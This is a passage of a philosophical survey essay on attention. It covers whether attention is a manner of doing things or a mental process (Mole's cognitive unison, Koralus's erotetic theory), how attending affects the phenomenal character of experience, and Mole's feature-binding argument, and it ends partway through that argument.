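# Whether attention is a way of doing things or a thing in the mind, and how it shapes experience

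## The two questions about attention

Paying attention means letting some things occupy the mind at the expense of others. A listener follows one voice in a crowded room, and a student thinking through a proof stops hearing the traffic. People often direct their attention on purpose, but just as often a sudden noise draws it away. Psychologists have studied attention for well over a century without agreeing on what it is. Karl Groos complained in 1896 that the question "What is attention?" had no generally recognised answer. Wayne Wu quotes him in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science and notes that the scepticism remains. Philosophers returned to the subject fairly recently, after a long neglect. They disagree about what kind of thing attention is and how it affects our experience.

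In *The Representational Character of Experience*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2004) imagines looking at two red pinpoint lights against a black background and shifting attention from one to the other. Suppose that the lights match exactly and that neither changes. The eyes need not move either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention*, participants in typical laboratory tasks keep their gaze on a central spot while they direct attention elsewhere. Yet something about the experience is different after the shift. The example raises two disputed questions. The category question is what shifted, and so what category attention belongs to. The experience question is what the shift did to the experience.

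### Manner or item

Adverbialists about attention think that to pay attention is to do something attentively, and that no separate process of attending goes on alongside the looking, driving or reading. They think attention is like haste. A woman who packs hastily and then drives hastily has done two things in the same manner, and has not carried an item called haste from the suitcase to the car. Similarly, it may be misleading to say that attention "moves" from the left light to the right one. Opponents of adverbialism take attention to be an item in its own right, whether a process, an act, an activity or a structure. We can call any such view an object account of attention.

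Yair Levy (2019), in *Is Attending a Mental Process?*, explains the difference with a contrast between haste and combustion, which he takes from Christopher Mole, the leading adverbialist. We explain combustion by identifying a process, burning, that takes place wherever there is combustion. We can't explain haste this way, because people can do almost anything hastily. Mole and Henry, in *What is Attention?*, give the examples of doing arithmetic, proof-reading and sewing on a button. They point out that knowing only that someone was hasty doesn't tell us which processes took place, and knowing only that someone sewed on a button doesn't tell us whether she hurried.

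This question matters for psychology. Researchers who look for the process of attention, or for the brain circuit that implements it, have tended to find different processes in different tasks, and some have concluded that the concept of attention is defective. Mole and Henry reply that the search was mistaken and the concept is sound, just as the concept of haste is sound even though no brain circuit implements it. Mole compares the attentive manner to unison in an orchestra. Levy thinks the researchers were right to look for a process but looked for the wrong kind, one with a built-in endpoint, like building a house, whereas attending is an activity that can go on indefinitely, like pushing a cart.

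The slogan "to attend is to do something attentively" is a modest claim by itself. Levy grants that people can do things attentively, and calls adverbialism in that thin sense undeniable. Adverbialism becomes controversial when it also denies that attending is itself something that goes on.

### Where the word "adverbial" comes from

Mole borrowed the label from an older dispute about perception. A penny held at an angle looks elliptical, although it is round. Sense-datum theorists reason from such cases roughly as follows. When something looks elliptical to you, you are aware of something that really is elliptical. The penny is not elliptical, so you are not directly aware of the penny. But accurate experiences shade by degrees into illusory ones, as you can see by slowly tilting the penny back, so the same account ought to cover both. They conclude that you are never directly aware of pennies,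 only of sense-data, which are objects (mental, on most versions of the theory) that have the properties things appear to have.

The argument depends mostly on its opening step, which Howard Robinson named the Phenomenal Principle. C. D. Broad defended it in 1923 by asking why the penny should look elliptical, rather than some other shape, if nothing elliptical is before the mind. Even if the principle is true, the argument has a gap, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) credits to French and Walters. A person could be aware of both the penny and a separate elliptical thing, so the sense-datum theorist needs a further premise to rule out awareness of the penny. Many philosophers also doubt that a purely physical world could contain mental ellipses. For such reasons the theory lost most of its supporters in the second half of the twentieth century,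 though some philosophers still defend it. Andrew Lee (2024), in *A Theory of Sense-Data*, argues that to have a perceptual experience is to be acquainted with private particulars that have every property they appear to have, rather like pictures inside one's head.

C. J. Ducasse in 1942 and Roderick Chisholm in 1957 rejected the opening step. They held that when something looks white to you, nothing white need be before your mind. You are sensing in a certain way, "whitely". The experience itself is not white, just as a slow walk contains no slow object. *PHI 575 Adverbialism*, a University of Kentucky course handout, translates "Paul had a pink sense datum" as "Paul sensed pinkly", which removes the apparent reference to a pink mental thing. This leaves a subject, an episode of sensing and the way the episode goes. Since you can sense whitely whether or not anything white is there, the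 same account covers accurate perception, illusion and hallucination.

An account made up entirely of ways of sensing is economical, but it has trouble explaining why someone who looks at a snow-covered churchyard seems to be aware of *something* white. An adverbialist might answer that the experience is of the snow because the snow causes it. Panayot Butchvarov objected that carbon monoxide can cause a headache without the headache being a consciousness of carbon monoxide, and the objection seems strong. Adverbialists also have to explain which sensed colour goes with which sensed shape, which is known as the many-property problem. Sense-datum theorists face the problem of the speckled hen, which looks to have many speckles but no definite number of them.

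Despite these difficulties, Uriah Kriegel has revived adverbialism about perception as a theory of consciousness. *How to be an adverbialist about phenomenal intentionality* (2018) defends this revival by treating experiences as events that adverbs modify. The paper argues that if the adverb instead attributes a psychological type to the person, the view merely rewords the relational theories it was meant to replace. Chisholm himself gave an adverbial account of sensing but not of perceiving or thinking, and *Sensing, Perceiving, Thinking* (1979) examines the reasons for this restriction.

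Levy compares the older adverbialism, about perception, with the newer one, about attention. The first does away with a mental object of perception, and the second with a mental process of attention. The parallel holds only up to a point, because the perceptual adverbialist keeps the act of sensing and removes the thing sensed. The adverbialist about attention keeps both the activity, such as seeing or driving, and its object, such as a light or the road, and removes only a supposed extra act of attending. Butchvarov's complaint therefore does not apply to adverbialism about attention. If seeing is a relation to a light, then seeing attentively is a relation to the same light, so the attention has an object. Neither view requires the other. A philosopher who believed in sense-data could say that to attend to a red one is simply to sense it attentively, and a philosopher who thought that people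 sense redly could still believe in a process that selects some sensings over others.

### What attending does to experience

Discussing how attention shapes experience requires two terms. The *phenomenal character* of an experience is what it is like for the subject to have it, such as what it is like to see a certain shade of green or to feel a sharp pain. Its *representational content* is how it presents the world as being, which can be accurate or inaccurate. For example, a visual experience of an X-shaped thing ahead of you is accurate only if there is an X-shaped thing ahead of you.

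*Supervenience* is a relation of dependence. A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The final score of a football match supervenes on the goals, because two matches with different scores must have had different goals, although matches with the same score may also have had different goals. *Representationalism*, or intentionalism, is the view that phenomenal character supervenes on representational content. If a tomato looks different to you today than it did yesterday, a representationalist holds that your experience today presents the tomato, or something around it, as different.

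Chalmers defines representationalism a little differently, as an identity, and the difference matters for attention. He distinguishes *pure* representational properties, which consist in representing a certain content, from *impure* ones, which consist in representing that content in a certain manner, such as in vision rather than in belief, or consciously rather than unconsciously. He observes that almost all representationalists need to refer to manner, because it seems that most contents can also be represented unconsciously, with no phenomenal character. He defends the impure version of representationalism.

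Representationalists have reasonable answers to other proposed counterexamples, but the two lights are harder to explain. Christopher Peacocke described an observer who sees two trees at different distances as equally tall, although the nearer one fills more of the visual field. Representationalists reply that the experience also represents the trees' distances or visual angles, which differ. Shifting attention often clearly changes the content of experience, as when you attend to a word and see the shapes of its letters more exactly. But the pinpoint lights have hardly any further detail to take in. Chalmers regards cases of this sort as the most plausible candidates for experiences that differ in phenomenal character but have the same content.

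Chalmers suggests three replies on the representationalist's behalf. First, the experience might represent the attended light's position or colour more specifically. This idea is usually stated in terms of *determinable* and *determinate* properties, which are less and more specific versions of one property, as red is to scarlet. The unattended light might look to be somewhere on the left, and the same light, once attended, might look to be in a fairly exact spot there. Second, the experience might represent the attended light as more salient. Chalmers admits that it is not completely clear what sort of property salience is, and he allows that it may be relative to a subject at a time. If so, the content concerns the observer as well as the lights. Third, if neither of these replies works, the representationalist can say that the observer goes from representing a content inattentively to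 representing the same content *attentively*.

This last reply concedes more than the others, because it allows that two experiences with the same content can differ in what they are like. Representationalism in the supervenience sense rules that out. Chalmers can accept the concession because his impure version already includes manners of representation. It is less obvious whether other representationalists can, and in a set of lecture slides Chalmers asks how many manners one can admit while keeping to the spirit of the view. In 2004 he took as his null hypothesis that every phenomenal difference between visual experiences is also a difference in content, and held that only strong evidence should lead us to give it up.

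The slides, Chalmers, in *Consciousness First?*, sort the possible answers to the experience question into five hypotheses. On three of them, attending changes what one experiences:

- the attended light appears to have different precise properties, such as a greater brightness;
- the experience presents the light's properties at a finer grain;
- the experience presents the light as salient, or as attended.

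On the remaining two views, attending to something changes how one experiences it. Either the observer has a different relation to the same content, perceiving it attentively, or attention adds a raw feel that represents nothing. Philosophers often call such a feel *mental paint*, a metaphor of Gilbert Harman's that Ned Block adopted for features of experience that go beyond both the objects perceived and what is represented about them. Chalmers raises a difficulty for the raw feel. Attention is always directed at something, such as the left light or the right one, and it is hard to see how a feel that represents nothing could be directed at either.

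Blurred vision helps show the difference between "what" and "how". If you take off your glasses while looking at the snowy churchyard, the scene blurs. The natural description is that the churchyard does not seem to have changed and you are just seeing it in a different way. Some representationalists, including Michael Tye, dispute that description, and the same disagreement arises about attention.

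### Four combinations

Answering the category question does not settle the experience question, or vice versa. The answers can therefore be combined into four positions, each with a different account of what happens when attention shifts to the left light.

| | Attending changes what is experienced | Attending changes how it is experienced |
|---|---|---|
| **Attention is a manner** | The observer looks at the lights in a new manner, and as a result the left one appears different, for example more exactly placed. | The observer sees the same scene as before but now sees the left light attentively, and that is the whole difference. |
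| **Attention is an item** | A process selects the left light, and the experience that results has a different content. | A process or activity brings the left light to the foreground without altering how the scene appears to be. |

Sebastian Watzl's view belongs in the bottom right cell. He takes attention to be the process that gives a mind its structure of priorities, and he denies that differences in content can capture what attending does to experience. Jesse Prinz's theory fits the bottom left, at least for the question of what gets into experience at all, because he identifies attention with the process that makes represented contents conscious by passing them on to working memory. In his slides, Chalmers attributes to Declan Smithies the view that attention is a mode of consciousness, which belongs in the top right. No view fits the top left as clearly, but an adverbialist could easily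 take that position by adopting Bence Nanay's proposal that attending makes the properties we perceive more determinate. The proposal concerns the contents of experience and leaves open whether attention is a process.

The position in the top left cell is consistent, because the way someone does a thing can affect the result. A hasty reader misses words and ends up with a different idea of the page, and an attentive observer may likewise end up with a different experience of the lights. The position in the bottom right cell is also consistent, because a process can change how something is done without changing what is done. A night's rest, for example, is a process that can change how a singer sings a song without changing which song she sings.

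The word "attentively" is the main source of confusion because it appears in both debates. Adverbialists about attention use it to describe how a person does something, while Chalmers, in his last reply, uses it to describe how an experience represents its content. Someone could accept his reply and still insist that a process of attention makes the experience represent its content that way.

Both questions also involve a claim about supervenience, but the two claims concern different things. Levy agrees with Mole that anyone who identifies attention with mental processes must hold that attention supervenes on them, so that two people cannot differ in whether they are attending unless their mental processes differ. A counterexample would be two people with the same mental processes, only one of whom is attending. Representationalism holds that the phenomenal character of experience supervenes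 on its content, so a counterexample to it would be two experiences with the same content but different phenomenal character. The example of the two lights may be a counterexample to representationalism, but it doesn't refute the claim about attention, because every shift of attention in it could come with a change in mental processing.

### Objects and places

Psychologists also ask whether people allocate attention to places or to things, a separate question that sounds like the category question. Experiments have found that people shift attention more readily within a single object than across an equal distance between two objects, an effect psychologists call *object-based attention*. This complicates the simplest picture, on which attention is like a spotlight that falls on a region and takes in whatever is there.

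Despite its name, object-based attention has nothing to do with object accounts of attention. The psychologists' "object" is the thing attended to, such as a light or a face, whereas defenders of object accounts regard attention itself as an item rather than a manner of doing things. Adverbialists can accept all the findings on object-based attention, since a person can look attentively at a thing as well as at a place. A defender of the process view can likewise accept that the process works on places alone. The two lights could not settle the psychologists' question of whether people attend to things or places, because each light has its own place, and anyone who shifts attention between the lights also shifts it between places.

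## Attention as a way of doing things

The adverbial idea is much older than its name. In 1689 John Locke listed attention among the "modes of thinking" in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. For Locke, we are in a reverie when ideas float through the mind unnoticed, and we are attending when we notice the ideas that come along and register them in memory. We are studying when the mind chooses one idea, considers it from all sides and resists the pull of others. A mode is a way of doing something, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of limping and ambling, which are ways of walking. A theory of walking needs very little added to it to explain limping, and Locke thought a theory of thinking would likewise leave little to say about attention. On his view, attention also cannot help explain how thinking is possible, just as strolling cannot explain how walking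 is possible.

Over the next two centuries, writers came to think that attention needed its own theory, and they used it to explain perception, memory, judgement and even the dexterity of jugglers. William James tried to simplify matters in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by proposing that two processes probably occur together whenever we attend. We adjust our sense organs, as when we turn an ear towards a sound, and we prepare from within, which James understood as a kind of imagining. In an example he took from Hermann von Helmholtz, if you play a G on the piano and keep imagining its sound while you play a low C, you can hear the G as an overtone within the C. According to James, listening for the overtone consists in imagining its sound.

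F. H. Bradley had already rejected this kind of account in 1886, in an article arguing that there is no special activity of attention. On his view, any function of body or mind counts as active attention if an interest prompts it and it leaves us engrossed in its product. Bradley therefore identified attention by its cause and its result, although he later changed his mind. Mole (2011), in *Attention Is Cognitive Unison*, objects that people can attend without interest. For example, a sleepless traveller on a muggy night may find his attention turning listlessly and repeatedly to a fly circling the ceiling.

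In 1949, Gilbert Ryle discussed attention among what he called heed concepts, which apply to activities such as driving carefully or whistling with concentration. He remarked that a camera seems to miss what is special about such activities. For Ryle, to say that a man is driving with care is to say that he is driving and would have coped with other demands of the same sort if they had come up. He compared this with saying that a bird is migrating, which tells us more than that it is flying towards Africa but does not report a second thing the bird is doing. Mole notes a limit to the comparison. The bird flies south because it is migrating, but a man's attention explains only why he plays the piano well, not why he plays it.

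In a 1964 book on attention, Alan White called it "polymorphous", meaning that it can take many forms. He compared attending with practising. If you know only that someone is practising, you cannot tell whether she is playing scales or taking penalty kicks. Ryle had emphasised what an attentive person would have done in other circumstances, whereas White emphasised how the things she is actually doing relate to one another and to her goals. Mole's theory follows White on this point.

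### The search for a single process

Experimental psychologists mostly looked for processes, as James had. Donald Broadbent's *Perception and Communication* (1958) set the agenda by treating the brain rather like a telephone exchange. Broadbent supposed that a large-capacity system handles everything that reaches the senses and feeds one with much less capacity. His followers identified attention with getting through the bottleneck between the two systems, and spent decades trying to locate that bottleneck.

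Broadbent thought the bottleneck comes early in perception, so that we detect only simple features of things we ignore, such as the fact that people are talking next door, and not what they mean. But experiments showed that the meanings of ignored items can affect people's later responses. Broadbent's opponents thought the bottleneck comes late, so that attention determines only what we notice and remember. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2002 finding that refutes this too. Attention changes activity in the lateral geniculate nuclei, through which signals from the eye pass on their way to the visual cortex. The debate had already come to seem fruitless by the early 1990s.

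Alan Allport and two colleagues had raised a different problem in 1972. Their participants repeated speech aloud as they heard it while sight-reading piano music, and neither task interfered with the other. If attention were a single channel, two demanding tasks should have competed for it. In the title of a later review of twenty-five years of research, Allport asked whether psychologists had been asking the wrong questions.

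Some psychologists concluded that the concept itself was at fault. Anderson (2021), in *Stop Paying Attention to Attention*, argues that attention is not a "thing". He thinks psychologists who treat it as one trick themselves into believing they have an explanation and miss the chance to find the real causes. He believes the concept has fragmented so badly that psychology should eliminate it. Bernhard Hommel and colleagues titled a 2019 paper *No one knows what attention is*, and Mole and Henry count them, with Anderson, among theorists who suggest that, strictly speaking, attention does not exist.

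The philosopher Henry Taylor (2015) draws a milder conclusion in *Against Unifying Accounts of Attention*. He questions "attention essentialism", his term for the assumption that all instances of attention, and nothing else, share some set of properties. An essentialist theory must fit the clear cases without presupposing the notion of attention it is meant to explain. Taylor argues that four leading theories, including Mole's, have trouble with one requirement or the other. He suggests that "attention" covers a family of similar things, as "game" does, and that "species" in biology may be another such word. He thinks statements about attention can still be literally true, and that each of the four theories may describe some instances of it.

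Adverbialists think the mistake lies in looking for a process common to all attention, not in the concept of attention. They also think that some general questions about attention have no general answer. Hasty arithmetic and hasty sewing take different amounts of time, and Mole and Henry expect attentive colour discrimination and attentive search to differ in the same way. But a variety of processes does not by itself establish adverbialism. Mole points out that several processes are responsible for memory, and that we can explain memory by identifying each of them. Whether a similar list could explain attention depends on whether the processes on it ever occur without attention.

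### Combustion and haste

Mole separates manners from processes by asking whether we must first understand what something is or what it is for things to happen in that way. We must know what combustion is before we can say what it would be for something to happen in a combustion-like way, so Mole calls combustion a "process-first" phenomenon. Mole calls haste "adverbial" because we understand it by first understanding what it is to do something hastily.

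He also gives a more formal criterion. We classify events by process when we sort them by the properties that some object has or gains, as when a burning log turns to ash. We classify events by manner when we sort them by the events' own properties. If a woman packs a suitcase hastily, the hastiness belongs to the packing, not the suitcase.

Koralus's 2014 paper *The Erotetic Theory of Attention*, which defends a rival adverbialist theory, develops one of Mole's examples. Martian scientists want to know what employment is. One visits a factory and concludes that it consists of arm and hand movements. Another watches a sports commentator and concludes that it consists of perceiving and speaking. They agree that it must be one or the other. Studying more occupations would not help them, because whether an activity is employment depends on how it relates to things like the person's reasons for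 doing it.

Watzl, in *Attention is Cognitive Unison*, his review of Mole's book of that name, agrees that haste intuitively differs from combustion but doubts that the criterion can settle harder cases. Walking could be a process or a manner of moving about, and the criterion seems to give both answers, because the walker gains a new location and the movement itself also changes as it goes on. Felipe De Brigard raised a similar doubt about neural synchrony, in which groups of neurons fire in the same rhythm. Mole replied in the Brains Blog's *Symposium on Philipp Koralus, "The Erotetic Theory of Attention"* that only events have rhythms, so synchrony is a manner in which firing occurs, even if scientists also study the processes that bring it about. De Brigard thought that cognitive unison fitted the data better than many alternatives, but that the evidence did not yet rule out a unifying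 description of the underlying processes. Mole's reply does not settle the case of walking, and adverbialists need attention to be clearly more like haste than like walking.

### Cognitive unison

An adverbialist also has to say which way of doing things attention is. Mole compares attention to unison in an orchestra. Unison is not one of the players, and a violinist may play exactly the same notes when the orchestra is in unison and when it is not. Mole thinks a mental process can likewise contribute to attention on one occasion and not on another, depending on what the rest of the mind is doing.

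His definition applies to a person performing some task, *T*. The *background set* of *T* contains all the cognitive resources that she could, with understanding, use to serve *T*. She performs *T* attentively if and only if no resource in that set is occupied with activity that does not serve *T*. Her performance then displays cognitive unison.

Mole uses "task" to mean something the person is doing, as she herself would describe it, such as making tea or looking for car keys. The phrase "with understanding" means that her grasp of what she is doing must guide the use of the resource. Watzl finds this part of the theory unclear, since Mole says little about such guidance except that it enables the person to deal with alternatives. The definition rules out irrelevant activity but sets no minimum amount of relevant activity, so some of her resources may be idle.

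Suppose a woman is proofreading a page. Her background set includes whatever she could use to recognise words, hold a sentence in mind and recall spellings. In a silent room these resources either serve the proofreading or do nothing, so she is proofreading attentively. Then she puts on a piano sonata. If the resources she uses to follow the melody could not help with proofreading, they lie outside the background set, and she is still proofreading with full attention. She may also give the sonata her full attention. Mole thinks a person can give two tasks full attention when the tasks share no resources, and this is how he understands the people in Allport's experiment who sight-read while repeating speech.

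She then replaces the sonata with a song in her own language. Some of the resources she could use to read the page now go to following the lyrics. By Mole's definition, she is no longer giving either task her full attention. Hearing "moon" in the song may use the same resource as reading "moon" on the page, but only the reading helps her proofread.

Mole refines the definition because tasks often include smaller tasks. Suppose that the woman hums as she reads. She could proofread by reading aloud, so her voice seems to belong to the background set, and the humming seems to spoil her attention. Under the refined definition, which Koralus quotes, it is enough that she is carrying out some task that she understands to be a way of proofreading, and that the resources for that task are free of irrelevant activity. Her voice is no use for reading silently, so she can hum and still proofread attentively,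 provided that the humming doesn't interfere with her inner speech.

Most people would say that the woman listening to the song is still paying some attention to the page. Mole can agree, up to a point. In the Brains Blog discussion he compares attention with being qualified for a job. An employer who lists the necessary qualifications has also defined partial qualification, because candidates can fall short of the list to various degrees. He also does not think that a theory of attention should include a single scale. We can ask whether one golfer is more skilled than another, but hardly whether a golfer is more skilled than a surgeon. Koralus was not satisfied and quoted a passage of the book in which Mole says that cases of less than unison "are not cases of attention at all". The two statements are consistent, since a partially qualified candidate is not qualified. But they leave Mole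 with the odd result that the remark that the woman is paying some attention, taken literally, means that she comes close to paying attention.

### Dominance in a competition

Mole designed his theory to have much in common with one that neuroscientists already used. According to the *biased competition* theory, which Robert Desimone and John Duncan set out in 1995, the things we perceive compete for processing at many levels of the brain, and processing one tends to suppress processing of the others. Other signals influence this competition without deciding its outcome. If you are looking for a red mug on a crowded desk, for example, your goal gives red things an advantage in the visual competition. As the mug begins to win there, it also gains support in the parts of the brain that prepare your hand to reach.

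A psychologist could read this as a process theory, in which attention is the process of tilting the contests, but Mole and Henry object that this confuses attention with its causes. The contests include the failed suppression of the mug by everything else on the desk, and some suppression occurs whenever several things are in view. The mug stands out because the processing of it has become dominant. Dominance is a matter of how a process is going in relation to others, not which process it is, so on this reading the theory already treats attention as a way of doing things.

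Mole and Henry use this reading to answer a common complaint. Critics suspect that attention must send the tilting signals, in which case the theory presupposes what it is supposed to explain. Mole and Henry reply that the signals can come from anywhere, because processing is attentive if it dominates, whatever the source of its advantage. Duncan, for example, regards a pair of frontal and parietal networks as one especially influential source among many. Sabine Kastner and others regard the same regions as a specialised circuit for attention, so the adverbial reading suits Duncan's version of the theory much better than Kastner's. Watzl suggests that one could resist the adverbial reading even for Duncan's version by identifying attention with the whole competition, understood as one large process.

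Mole and Henry reason similarly about working memory, the short-term store that people use to keep a telephone number in mind. Holding something in working memory can interfere with a visual search, and the two tasks activate overlapping brain regions, so some researchers have proposed that a single limited process underlies both. But not every memory task interferes with attending elsewhere. Mole and Henry say that tasks interfere when the processes that carry them out happen to overlap. Hasty mental arithmetic might interfere with a hasty search, but that would not show that haste consists of the mechanisms they share. This explanation needs separate evidence about which mechanisms two tasks share, since the claim that attention is a way of doing things does not predict which tasks will interfere.

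### Attending as answering a question

Koralus agrees with Mole that attention is a manner of doing things and that, strictly speaking, people attend to tasks. He calls his account *erotetic*, which means "concerning questions". He proposes that every task determines a question whose answer would show that the task is complete. If you are looking for a banana, the question is where there is a banana, and if you are adding two and two, it is what number they make. Koralus thinks of a question as a structured set of possible answers, not a sentence, so an animal without language could have one.

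Koralus takes the structure from linguistics. A question is a pair ⟨*F*, *D*⟩, in which *D* is a domain of candidates and *F* is a function that turns each candidate into a possible answer. For "Who smokes?", *D* is the set of persons, and *F* takes any person *x* to the proposition that *x* smokes. An answer must also emphasize something in *D*. "*John* smokes" answers the question, but "John *smokes*" does not, because smoking is not a person. In perception, Koralus suggests, focus plays the role of emphasis. By focus he means what psychologists call selective attention, which picks out an object, place or property. During a search, focus can jump from one object to another while the person attends to the same task throughout.

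The proofreader's question might be "Where is there a misprint?" *D* is then the set of places on the page, and *F* maps each place *x* to the proposition that there is a misprint at *x*. If her focus reaches "teh" and her visual system registers the error, an answer has occurred. She is attentive to the extent that she recognises answers when they occur and does not mistake other things for answers.

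Koralus suggests that a statistic like *d′* could make this precise. Psychologists use *d′* to measure how well someone detects a signal:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose, with invented figures, that in silence the proofreader recognises 90 per cent of the misprints that her visual system registers under focus, and wrongly marks 10 per cent of the correct words. Her *d′* is about 2.6. With the song playing, the figures become 70 and 30 per cent, and her *d′* falls to about 1.0. She still attends to the page, but less than before, and we can measure her attention to the song separately.

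Koralus thinks this treatment of divided attention improves on Mole's. A driver talking on the phone may fail to notice a pedestrian while looking straight ahead, yet the road in general looks normal to her. If she doesn't attend to the road while she attends to the call, Mole's view seems to require that her attention flicker rapidly between the two, but people don't notice any flicker. Mole can avoid the flicker by saying she partially attends to both, but only in his derivative sense of "partially".

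In the Brains Blog discussion, Catherine Stinson asked why the theory needs questions, since a person might be able to tell that a task is complete without representing the conditions for its completion. Koralus answered that anyone who monitors a task has at least the aim of finding out whether it is complete, and that a question is the minimal way to represent such an aim. He added that he had not claimed to show that we *must* think of completion conditions as questions. Attention could therefore still be a graded sensitivity to progress in a task even if Stinson is right about the questions.

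### The careless driver and the careful one

Taylor tests Mole's theory of cognitive unison with an example of two drivers. The careless driver devotes 10 per cent of her available resources to the road and does nothing with the rest. The careful driver devotes 95 per cent to the road and uses some of the rest to think vaguely about dinner. We would ordinarily judge that the careful driver is attending to her driving and the careless driver is not, but Mole's definition implies the opposite, because only the careful driver is using resources for something else.

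One reply is that the careful driver attends to a wider task, driving and thinking about dinner. Taylor finds this ad hoc, and thinks it very odd that the driver could attend to the combination without attending to either part. The comparison with partly qualified candidates is a better reply, because the careful driver falls only a little short of unison and so is very nearly attentive. But it does not help with the careless driver, who fully meets the condition. An adverbialist could say that the careless driver is drowsy, not distracted, and that drowsiness is a different failing. Taylor observes, however, that psychologists count alertness as a kind of attention.

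Mole could also relax the definition, so that a person is attentive if at least some of her resources are in unison on the task. Taylor replies that people would then attend to walking whenever they walked, although they can plainly walk without attending to it. They would also attend to stimuli that experimenters ask them to ignore, because the brain still processes these to some extent. Watzl instead says that attentive action requires *enough* unison, which would avoid Taylor's cases if someone could say how much is enough. Koralus's theory ranks the drivers correctly without a threshold, as long as the careless driver is also worse at noticing how her driving is going.

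Critics complain that Mole makes full attention rare, since few people read, cook or drive for long without a stray thought like the careful driver's about dinner. Levy adds that listening and observing always involve some attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Mole accepts that full attention is rare, as the French psychologist Théodule Ribot did for a similar view in 1889. This is tolerable if Mole's account of partial attention is acceptable, since most of what we ordinarily call attention would then be an approximation to unison.

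### Attention without a task

Mole and Koralus tie attention to tasks. In *Human Attention as a Philosophical Problem*, Burnett (2025) suspects that philosophers took this connection from laboratory research. Burnett, a historian of science, mainly criticizes Wayne Wu, who understands attention as selection for action. In the twentieth century, much American research on attention served military needs, such as tracking targets and watching radar screens. Scientists may have studied attention as selection for a task because their equipment could test it and the Department of Defense would pay for it. Burnett suggests that the literature would be very different if the department's budget in the 1950s had gone to Tibetan monks for research on attention.

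Burnett grants that this history does not refute Wu, but thinks it suggests looking for counterexamples outside the usual experiments, and offers several. In the early 1960s the psychiatrist Arthur Deikman sat people in front of a blue vase and asked them to concentrate on it, with no further objective. Psychoanalysts cultivate a "free-floating" attention in which they try not to look for anything in particular. Burnett admits that Deikman's instruction can be described as a task, and Mole could readily agree, since he counts anything people are engaged in doing as a task. The psychoanalyst is harder for Koralus to explain, because a listener who tries not to look for anything in particular seems to have no set of possible answers in mind.

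Wu pressed a similar point against Koralus in the Brains Blog discussion. He imagined looking around with no purpose. His gaze rests on an object for seven seconds and then moves on, and he doesn't feel he has left anything unfinished. He seems to have looked attentively without any goal to monitor. Wu thought Mole could handle the case, since the relevant resources all served the looking. Koralus replied that even staring at a wall just to look succeeds only if one keeps looking at it. Someone who stares attentively will notice when her gaze wanders. If she doesn't care that her attention drifts from one thing to another, she is switching between tasks.

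The reply works for someone who means to keep staring, but is less convincing for someone looking idly. Koralus had argued in his paper that we should not posit a new task for each movement of focus in a visual search, because this would make tasks too fine-grained. He does not contradict himself, because he distinguishes movements of attention from movements of focus. But it is hard to see why each pause of an idle gaze should count as a new task, except that the theory requires it.

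Wandering thoughts raise the problem for Mole as well. In 2016 the philosopher Zachary Irving proposed that mind-wandering is unguided attention. A woman on a train might think of a holiday, then of an old friend, then of lunch. According to Irving, she is attending throughout, although nothing guides her from one thought to the next. If he is right, Mole's and Koralus's definitions both leave out a common kind of attention.

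Some daydreams are tasks, and Mole said that Koralus's theory can allow for these. A person who deliberately pictures the house she would like to build is trying to achieve something. Mole would probably deny that an aimless daydreamer is attending, since he regards daydreaming and distraction as opposites of attention. Locke also listed reverie separately from attention. Watzl objects that a daydreamer selects certain images at the expense of her surroundings, and that a theory of attention should explain this selectivity. Denying that aimless daydreamers attend also fits badly with Mole's argument against Bradley, which relied on the sleepless traveller. The traveller has hardly taken on listening to the fly as a task, yet Mole treats it as attention.

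An adverbialist could accept Irving's proposal by no longer tying the attentive manner to tasks. The woman on the train thinks of the holiday to the exclusion of the view from the window, and this selectiveness could be the manner in which she thinks. Attention would still be a way of doing things, but Mole would have to give up his definition of it.

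## The argument that attention is not a process

Attention could be a manner of doing things even if Mole is wrong about which manner it is. In 2011 he gave a separate argument that attention cannot be a cognitive process, and philosophers with rival theories, including Koralus and Wu, have endorsed it. Kranti Saran, in *Does Mole's Argument That Cognitive Processes Fail to Suffice for Attention Fail?* (2018), finds a version of it in Watzl's 2017 book, even though Watzl takes attention to be a high-level process.

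Saran explains why the argument appeals to philosophers with such different views. Psychologists associate many mechanisms with attention and have found nothing that unifies them. One could identify attention with a single mechanism, or with whichever of them happens to be at work. Mole's argument would rule out both options, and philosophers could then look for the unity of attention in what the whole person does. They might still not find any, since vigilance, absorption and focusing may have nothing in common at that level either.

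The argument concerns *feature binding*, in which the visual system combines an object's separate properties, such as its colour and its shape. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If attention is a cognitive process, then two events that involve the same cognitive processes cannot differ in whether they are instances of attention.
2. Some episodes of feature binding are instances of attention.
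3. Some episodes of the same feature binding are not instances of attention.
4. Therefore, attention is not a cognitive process.

Mole uses "cognitive process" broadly. A process counts as cognitive if, by operating on a representation, it immediately puts the person in a position to believe what the representation conveys, or to take some other attitude to it. Saran notes that both adding 5 and 7 and the hidden operations of the visual system meet this definition. This breadth makes Mole's conclusion sweeping, since he thinks you could know every process going on in someone, at any level of description, without having settled whether she is paying attention.

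The first premise is the supervenience claim that Levy and Mole both attribute to process theorists. Mole uses paperweights to show how such a claim can fail. No material, or list of materials, distinguishes paperweights from everything else, because there are lumps of every material that no one uses to hold down paper. Mole thinks that processes likewise fail to distinguish attention from everything else, and his main example is feature binding.

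### Feature binding and neglect

According to the psychologist Anne Treisman, when you see a red tomato and a green apple, one part of your brain detects red and green, and another detects the shapes of a tomato and an apple. This information does not include which colour goes with which shape, yet you can see that the tomato is the red one. Treisman called the problem of how the brain puts the features back together the *binding problem*.

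Treisman's solution, which she developed with collaborators in the 1980s, relies on location. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the colour and shape systems both register where things are, and that a place can hold only one visible object at a time. Treisman proposed that a "window" of variable size moves over the scene and shuts out information from all but one location, so any features that remain must belong together. When the window reaches the tomato's location, only red and the tomato shape get through.

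Experiments on visual search supported Treisman's theory. If you look for a red E among red Fs and green Es, neither its colour nor its shape is enough to pick it out, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that search times rise linearly with the number of letters. A single green E among red Es seems to pop out, however many red ones there are. The theory explains the difference, because only the search for the red E requires the observer to bind colour to shape at one place after another. Mole takes this work to support his premise that feature binding sometimes constitutes attention. He admits that this is an inference to the best explanation and that a better one could turn up.

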